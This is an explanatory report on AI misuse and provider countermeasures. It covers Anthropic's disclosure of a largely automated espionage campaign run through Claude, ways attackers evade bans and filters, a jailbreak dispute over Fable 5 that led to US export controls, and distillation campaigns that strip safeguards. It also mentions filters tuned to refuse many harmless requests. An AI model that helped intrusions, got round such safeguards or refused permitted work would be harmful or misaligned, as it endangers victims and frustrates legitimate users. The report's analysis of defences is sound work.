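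Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate", worked with the authorities, and improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks. It disclosed the operation publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

The bans cut the group off from Claude but did not remove the group from networks it had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed lasting access to other teams, and in one intrusion Claude had created a hidden user account. Only the victims could shut off this access, so the warnings mattered to them at least as much as the bans.

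### How a provider can protect people abroad

A provider can protect people even in countries with no AI companies or AI rules, because it acts at the source of the attack. It has five main ways to do this, most of which depend on the provider continuing to host the model.

| Measure | How it works on a hosted model | If attackers run the weights themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Attackers can train the refusals away |
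| Classifiers | Automated checks flag or block dangerous requests and answers | Attackers can leave the checks out |
| Monitoring across accounts | Investigators connect requests that look harmless one at a time | The provider sees no requests |
| Bans | The provider closes the attackers' accounts | There is no account to close |
| Warnings | The provider tells victims, governments and other companies | The provider can warn only of what it learns elsewhere |

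Refusals and classifiers can stop misuse before any harm occurs, but they work inconsistently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian user building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but did so less consistently when the user hid the purpose.

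Classifiers can limit what a user gets even when they do not drive the user away. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals reached Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it. The classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the older models' help was mostly clerical. This partial protection is useful only if no other company offers the researcher a stronger model with looser checks.

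Monitoring takes longer, because a suspicious pattern has to build up before anyone can recognise it. In the 2025 campaign, sustained activity eventually led to detection, but some intrusions finish much sooner. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation will rarely save the first victim from such an attack, though it can protect later ones.

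Monitoring gives the provider information that no victim's government has. A government might notice strange logins at one of its ministries, but Anthropic could see the operators' instructions, their targets in other countries and the model sorting the stolen files. A victim abroad benefits from this information only if the company passes it on, and the words "as appropriate" leave much of that decision to the company.

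The number of accounts a provider bans is a poor measure of how many people it stops, because one person can have many accounts. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news with Claude.

### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic's 2025 disclosure contained no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, domain names or traces of malware, that other security teams could look for in their own records. A chemical company could learn from it what kind of attack to expect, but not whether this group had already broken in. Anthropic also named no victims and did not give its evidence that the Chinese state was responsible. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting the victims, but readers could not check the central claims.

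Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90% on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which reached several operations per second at the peak. That is faster than a person can type, so it is good evidence that software was driving the work. But Anthropic can see only the use of Claude, so the estimate leaves out anything the group did by hand or with another company's model. If the group did much work in those ways, Claude's share of the whole campaign was smaller.

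The estimate also counts tasks, not decisions. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. The case shows that a few operators could attack many organisations at once, which is worrying, but it does not show that a model could run a spying campaign alone. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it urges defenders to adopt AI and sells a model they could use.

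*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya on the 832 banned accounts, raises the possibility that more sophisticated attackers choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, Anthropic's case files overrepresent careless attackers relative to the most skilled ones.

Later evidence makes the 2025 account more believable. Anthropic published indicators for many of its 2026 cases, and says the 2025 group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. One case involves Russian spies who stole data from guests on hotel Wi-Fi networks, a method Microsoft had described separately in July 2026.

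Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar automation in an attack on a Japanese technology firm. A suspected Chinese group used AI tools that could search for weaknesses and test them with little human oversight. This makes Anthropic's general account more credible, though it doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentage.

### What users do after a refusal or a ban

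Anthropic did not say in its 2026 report whether the group behind the 2025 campaign had returned, but other users did. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists, some of them at military institutions, access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid where the traffic came from, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and had changed it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

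Some groups prepare for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try a script that opens premium AI accounts, passes verification and immediately cancels the subscriptions. Another pooled accounts for Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behind a single relay. Losing one account is a minor setback for a group with a steady supply. Companies that copy models by distillation rely on the same kind of fraudulent accounts.

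Attackers can also use other people's accounts. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. SecurityBrief reports on a case from Google in which an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account. Banning the account holder in such cases punishes the victim, so the provider has to find the stolen key and get the owner to replace it.

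A refusal may also fail to stop a project with other resources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

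The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models that the police teams ran on their own computers, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The campaign seems to have reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably protected Japanese voters more than ChatGPT's refusal did, because people can write such posts without AI, and the user's reports implied that at least hundreds of staff across China worked on covert online campaigns.

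Banning a user has the least effect when the user has already built a tool that runs without the company's model. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could stop the consultant from using Claude for design help but could not shut the platform down. A group in Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software and had built a simulation toolkit that works offline before Anthropic banned the group.

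Open models can also be part of the attack itself. Google found the Russian state group APT28 using malware that got its commands from a model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Hugging Face could block those requests, but APT28 could then run the same model on its own server.

These cases do not show how often bans work, because providers learn only about banned users who return and get caught, not about a fraudster who gives up or a spy who switches to a downloaded model. Bans probably stop opportunists more often than state groups like the one in the 2025 campaign, but the published cases do not show how much more often.

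### How far sharing between companies closes the gap

Many groups use several models from the start, so each provider may see only part of an operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the foreign groups OpenAI had caught typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models. One set of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to look into using the Chinese model DeepSeek to automate phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes an influence operation that used both ChatGPT and Claude.

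When AI companies share signals of misuse, one company can act on what another discovers. In Kenya, a user was producing batches of 50 political posts meant to look like the views of ordinary citizens. OpenAI noticed a previously banned user returning to its service and told Anthropic, which then found the operation on Claude and removed it. Without the tip, Anthropic might have seen only someone writing a lot of short posts. The same user was also writing advertisements for Kenyan shops in exactly the same way.

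To see what a quick tip-off can achieve, suppose that a group can choose among three equally good hosted models, and that each provider needs three weeks to notice the group.

| Arrangement | Time the group has with a good model |
|---|---|
| No provider shares what it finds | 9 weeks |
| Two providers share at once, the third does not | 6 weeks |
| All three share at once | 3 weeks |
| All three share, but an equally good open-weight model exists | No limit |

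The figures are invented, and they assume that the group uses one model at a time and that a tip is enough for the other providers to recognise the group. The second assumption is often wrong. An internet address or an email address is useless once the group changes it, and a stolen key points to an innocent customer. Descriptions of how a group works stay useful for longer, because habits are harder to change than addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group also recommends watching for traffic from the relay services that pool accounts, which would catch many users of the same service at once.

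Privacy arrangements also limit how well providers can detect misuse. Some business customers pay for a service under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. The life-science platform used such a service to hide its content, and after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through other companies with the same arrangement. Anthropic now argues that providers of advanced biological abilities need to keep some data and check who their users are. That would make misuse easier to detect but also require honest laboratories to entrust unpublished research to a foreign company.

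The three American companies already share signals without a treaty. Foreign governments could provide help that the companies cannot. The victims' governments can help remove intruders from networks, and police where the operators live can arrest them. Arrests are unlikely when the operators work for that country's own government, as Anthropic believes they did in 2025. Chinese model providers could close some of the remaining gaps by acting on American tips, but they would have to act against a group that their own state sponsors.

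## The June 2026 US order closing two Claude models to foreigners

A provider can ban an account for misuse only after detecting the misuse. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to keep dangerous users out in advance by ordering Anthropic to stop giving all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless the company first obtained a licence. The controls lasted 18 days and were the first export controls the United States had enforced to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

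### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, with filters meant to block cybersecurity requests that could help an attacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which defenders look for flaws in important software before attackers find them. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* puts the membership at about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, in sectors such as energy, water and health.

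Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to act, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It disabled both models for every customer worldwide but kept its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, available.

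| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public in many countries | Vetted organisations in the US and abroad |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public again | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the list had around 100 names. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed closed to everyone for another four days.

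Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 remained closed to the public because Anthropic had restricted it from the start. In early July the company was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. A student in Lyon could therefore use Fable 5 again before a French water company could resume its scans with Mythos 5. Anthropic had also offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order cancelled the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

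The withdrawal was also conditional. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if the company breaks these promises or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

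### How a chatbot's answer became an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Export controls usually work by putting an item on a public list, so that every company selling it needs a licence. The letters avoid the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

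Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers on which the letter rested. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a rule that covered every foreigner, including civilians in countries such as Britain and Japan.

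The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an Ohio engineering firm that shows a controlled design to a Canadian employee is treated as having exported it to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a Canadian employee with a green card could see the same design without a licence.

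Whether any of this applies to a hosted model depends on the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not apply, because a user types a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's past positions support this reading. The department explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and companies concluded from its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

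Commerce has two possible answers. The first is that access transfers some of the technology because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much labour, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export, so the mere possibility of extraction is apparently not enough.

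The other answer is based on what the model writes. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this could cover outputs that help someone carry out a cyberattack. But this theory covers only dangerous outputs, so to justify closing the whole model to foreigners, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

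The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights than for customers who only asked questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later but did not concede the legal point. The final letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), still describes access to the models in terms of exports and deemed exports.

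### Why Americans lost access too

The order restricted access by nationality, but an internet address indicates only roughly where a user is. If Anthropic had blocked all foreign addresses, a French student in Boston could still have logged in, and each answer might have counted as an illegal export to France. Some people abroad would also have got through, using the same kind of relay networks that banned users rely on.

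To admit only Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or residence status of a very large number of people, and it had no reliable way to do so in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a further difficulty with business customers. A company may have built the model into a sales system or a programming tool that its foreign staff and contractors use. Their requests reach Anthropic under the company's account, and some requests come from automated agents rather than people.

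Strictly speaking, then, Anthropic itself cut off the Americans. The threat of criminal penalties and the short deadline are enough to explain the total shutdown. Checking nationality also seems to have been impractical, since the exemption of 26 June let approved organisations admit their foreign employees along with everyone else. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, since a worldwide outage puts more pressure on a government than a partial one.

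The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff for those two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, estimate that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But some of the researchers it did cover may have been the ones best able to repair the fault that worried the government.

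### The dispute over the bypass

The fault was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government had reason to take this seriously. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter. Amazon's researchers had found a gap in that filter within days of the release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's public account, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Officials warned in the letter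 that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, it found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration.

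Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. It had set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in that margin. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The company classed the Amazon finding as minor and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

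Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. But more than 80 security executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard Commerce had applied and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce's order contained no technical details, and Anthropic had received only a spoken description of the problem.

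On the published evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about this bypass, but its safeguards could still be improved. After the order, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

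A more serious allegation rests on one unnamed person. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not make clear which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. If the claim is true, Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't address the concern, because the group would have had the stronger model without most of its filters. The suspicion might explain why Commerce closed the tightly restricted Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, but so might their shared underlying model.

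Another anonymous source, this one close to Anthropic, told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic has said publicly that the government helped test the safeguards, which is not the same as approval.

Some observers saw the order as a punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had then labelled it a "supply-chain risk", and the company was fighting that label in court when the order arrived. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had received an order with penalties rather than a request.

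### What the closure protected

The order was an extremely effective way to switch off a hosted model. A single letter to the company ended access in every country that night, even for a spy with a hundred false accounts. The US government needed no treaty or help from foreign police. No other government could have done this to an American model.

The order protected much less against someone who only wanted the help that Amazon's researchers had obtained. That person could switch to GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 or even Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic never had to withdraw. If Anthropic's tests are right, the lead time for this ability was already zero, so closing Fable 5 added almost no protection.

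No public model, however, matched the full abilities of Mythos 5. Cutting off access to them would have protected people if an intruder was using Mythos 5 or if someone was about to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but neither has been established. Mythos 5's lead may not last long, since Nextgov reports that Chinese open-source models are beginning to show similar cyber abilities.

The closure certainly hurt defenders. It affected the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, which was using Mythos, and the power, water and health organisations that scanned their systems with it. Attackers who already have a working method can wait out an 18-day closure more easily than a hospital with an unrepaired flaw can. A ban on foreigners also shuts out testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Chatham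 House argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

Some of the benefit may outlast the closure. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, to tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to monitor reports of them around the clock. The company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so not all of this is due to the order, though the order probably made the company move faster. A government could have asked for such commitments before the release, without closing the models to anyone.

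### Reactions abroad

Five days after the order, G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian, France. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in advanced models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products could be cut off instantly. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) also reports that he promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

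India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared the concern about a sudden cut-off. He wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models so that they could protect their critical infrastructure. But customers who fear losing access also have a reason to look for another supplier. The heads of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which sell alternatives and stood to gain from the order, warned about the risks of depending on a few American companies.

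Other developers used it the same way. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and promoted it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to American policy. Only the marketing or the timing could have been a response, because nobody builds a competitive model that quickly. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining users since late 2024, well before Fable 5 was publicly known.

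The order gave buyers a new reason to move away from American models, as some were already doing. This matters for safety because the power Commerce used exists only while people rely on models that American companies host. The next order would not reach a foreign bank that had switched to a downloaded model. A threat to cut off access may therefore be most useful when a government rarely carries it out, and does so for reasons its allies can check.

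If customers move to a model hosted by a French provider instead, control passes from the US government to that provider and the French government. Several such providers in different countries would be harder for one government to control, though access could still be restricted at each provider.

On 26 June Commerce named organisations it trusted and stopped asking about the nationality of each employee. The same approach could have spared allied defenders, with allied governments vouching for their own power companies and safety institutes. Several delegations at Évian discussed with Lutnick a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies, according to three diplomatic sources quoted by Reuters, but the summit ended without a deal. Such a scheme would let Washington close a model to suspected attackers without taking it from a Japanese hospital. It would not affect access to Kimi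 K2.7, which could reproduce the exploit at the centre of the dispute.

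## Copying US models from abroad, and US limits on chips

The US government cannot order anyone to switch off Kimi K2.7, because its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Beijing company and has published the model's weights. To slow the development of such models, American companies try to stop Chinese developers from copying US models through distillation, and the government restricts the chips those developers train on.

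### What distillation copies and what it leaves behind

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In the simplest form, the student learns to give the same answers as the teacher. If x is a question and y is the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

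L = − Σ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over all the questions and answers the developer has collected. The loss L falls as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers.

The student model learns only from the teacher's outputs, without access to its weights, architecture or training data. Answers to programming questions make the student better at programming, and perhaps at related tasks, but teach it little virology. The developer also needs a fairly capable model to start from and enough chips to train it.

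Distillers often ask the teacher for a written chain of reasoning because it shows the student how to reach an answer. They can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and reward the student for high marks, which lets the student find solutions that the teacher never wrote. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That may be true of pure imitation, but it is less certain when the teacher grades the student's attempts.

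Outsiders find it hard to measure how much a given distillation campaign helps the developer, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) concedes even while arguing for sanctions. The benefit probably varies with the ability the developer wants to copy, the design of the student model and the skill of the people training it.

A copy can easily lack the original's safeguards. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the provider's computers, outside the model, so they aren't copied. Trained refusals carry over only if the copy's training data includes enough of them. A developer collecting programming answers has little reason to ask about nerve agents, and can delete any refusals it does collect. The copy may still pick up a dangerous skill, because writing good software and finding flaws in it are closely related abilities.

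But a company that copies a model can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that in November the company began offering outside developers a check that reviews requests and answers and returns a refusal when it finds a risk. The check is off unless a developer turns it on. Weak safeguards in a copied model are therefore partly the copying company's decision, and another government could require better ones.

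### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
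| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. A small set of carefully reasoned answers can teach a model more than millions of routine ones, so DeepSeek did not necessarily gain the least. The figures cover only traffic that Anthropic detected.

Anthropic identified who ran the campaigns by matching IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

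Anthropic saw DeepSeek asking Claude to write replies about dissidents and party leaders that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, raised a similar concern in an April memo. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he warned that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those guardrails have little to do with bioweapons or hacking, although the debate often treats all guardrails alike.

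In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic then accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* notes that this is nearly twice the total for the other three developers.

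The Alibaba traffic averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day across 25,000 accounts over 45 days. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so only monitoring across accounts would show anything odd.

The Alibaba campaign also continued after a public warning. It began on 22 April, Axios reported the White House memo the next day, and the campaign went on for another six weeks. Lawfare had found the memo underwhelming because the White House mostly promised to share information and help companies coordinate. The memo gave developers who were already breaking Anthropic's terms little new reason to stop.

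### Regional bans, resellers and subsidiaries

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The ban stops customers who follow the rules, such as a Shanghai hospital that wants help with its paperwork. A developer willing to break the rules can pay a reseller to use accounts it controls in permitted countries.

One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it, within hours according to Just Security. Banning accounts therefore raises the reseller's costs without cutting off its customers. Acting against the resellers themselves might do more, and Just Security proposes sanctioning their operators. Sanctions would work better if the countries where the resellers do business also shut them down.

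Chinese companies can legally obtain US AI services through foreign subsidiaries. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies that the Pentagon lists as having links to China's military. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) explains that the sales broke no law, because US rules restrict access from China but do not generally cover the foreign subsidiaries of listed firms. The Atlantic Council notes that the Pentagon's list restricts the Defense Department's own purchasing.

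OpenAI blocks mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. OpenAI defended this policy in the article, saying "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google serves customers in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation.

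OpenAI's approach has some merit because customers who sign up under their own names are easier to watch than those who hide behind resellers. In June, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. But the suspension came after the suspected copying, and OpenAI could not take back the answers those users had already received.

The three companies' different policies also limit what any one of them can achieve. If Anthropic refuses a Singapore subsidiary that Google accepts, the subsidiary can still train its own models on Gemini's outputs. It does lose the particular strengths of Anthropic's models, and distillers try to take the best from each model. The Atlantic Council argues that rules naming particular companies and countries will always lag behind corporate structures, which can change in weeks. It recommends that sellers find out who ultimately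 owns their customers, and that the United States involve its allies, because rules for three American companies do not bind anyone else.

### The September 2026 advisory

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies say that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

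The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. They report that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

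The dates in the advisory's section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The advisory lists about a dozen American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, and V3, the general model on which it built R1. The table compares DeepSeek's own release dates with those of some of the listed American models. The American dates come from Anthropic and from Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a page that compares that model with its rivals.

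| Date | DeepSeek | US model on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 24 March 2025 | V3 update | |
| 28 May 2025 | R1 update | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
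| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

None of the five American models in the table could have helped train the original R1, because they all came out after it. The agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families, including later updates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have contributed to the March and May 2025 updates, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2 in December. But the stated period would still not fit, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, well after mid-2025.

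The mistake makes the list poor evidence for the most important claim about R1, that copying explains how DeepSeek built it so cheaply. DeepSeek may still have copied US models. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older than R1, and Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024.

A smaller oddity is that the list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model published by OpenAI that anyone can learn from without a false account.

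The agencies recommend, but do not require, that American companies check identities more strictly, share what they learn with one another and with cloud providers, and change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that a provider might shorten the reasoning it shows, vary its style, or move the user to a weaker model without saying so.

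Changing the answers has an advantage over a ban, because a banned distiller knows it has lost an account and gets another, while one that receives worse answers may train on them for weeks. However, the agencies say distillers already test the quality of the answers to spot such countermeasures. False alarms would also harm honest customers. A university group that runs the same kind of question thousands of times could be mistaken for a distiller, and it might unknowingly publish results from a weakened model.

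### Moonshot's denial and the charge of double standards

Moonshot is at the centre of the dispute because of Kimi K3, a powerful model presented on 16 July 2026. Within days, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop it, and the September advisory repeated the charge. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude*, a report from Taiwan, says Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin responded by attributing K3's improvement to three of the company's own inventions: a training method that gets more out of the same data, a more efficient way of handling long tasks, and a better way of passing information between the model's layers.

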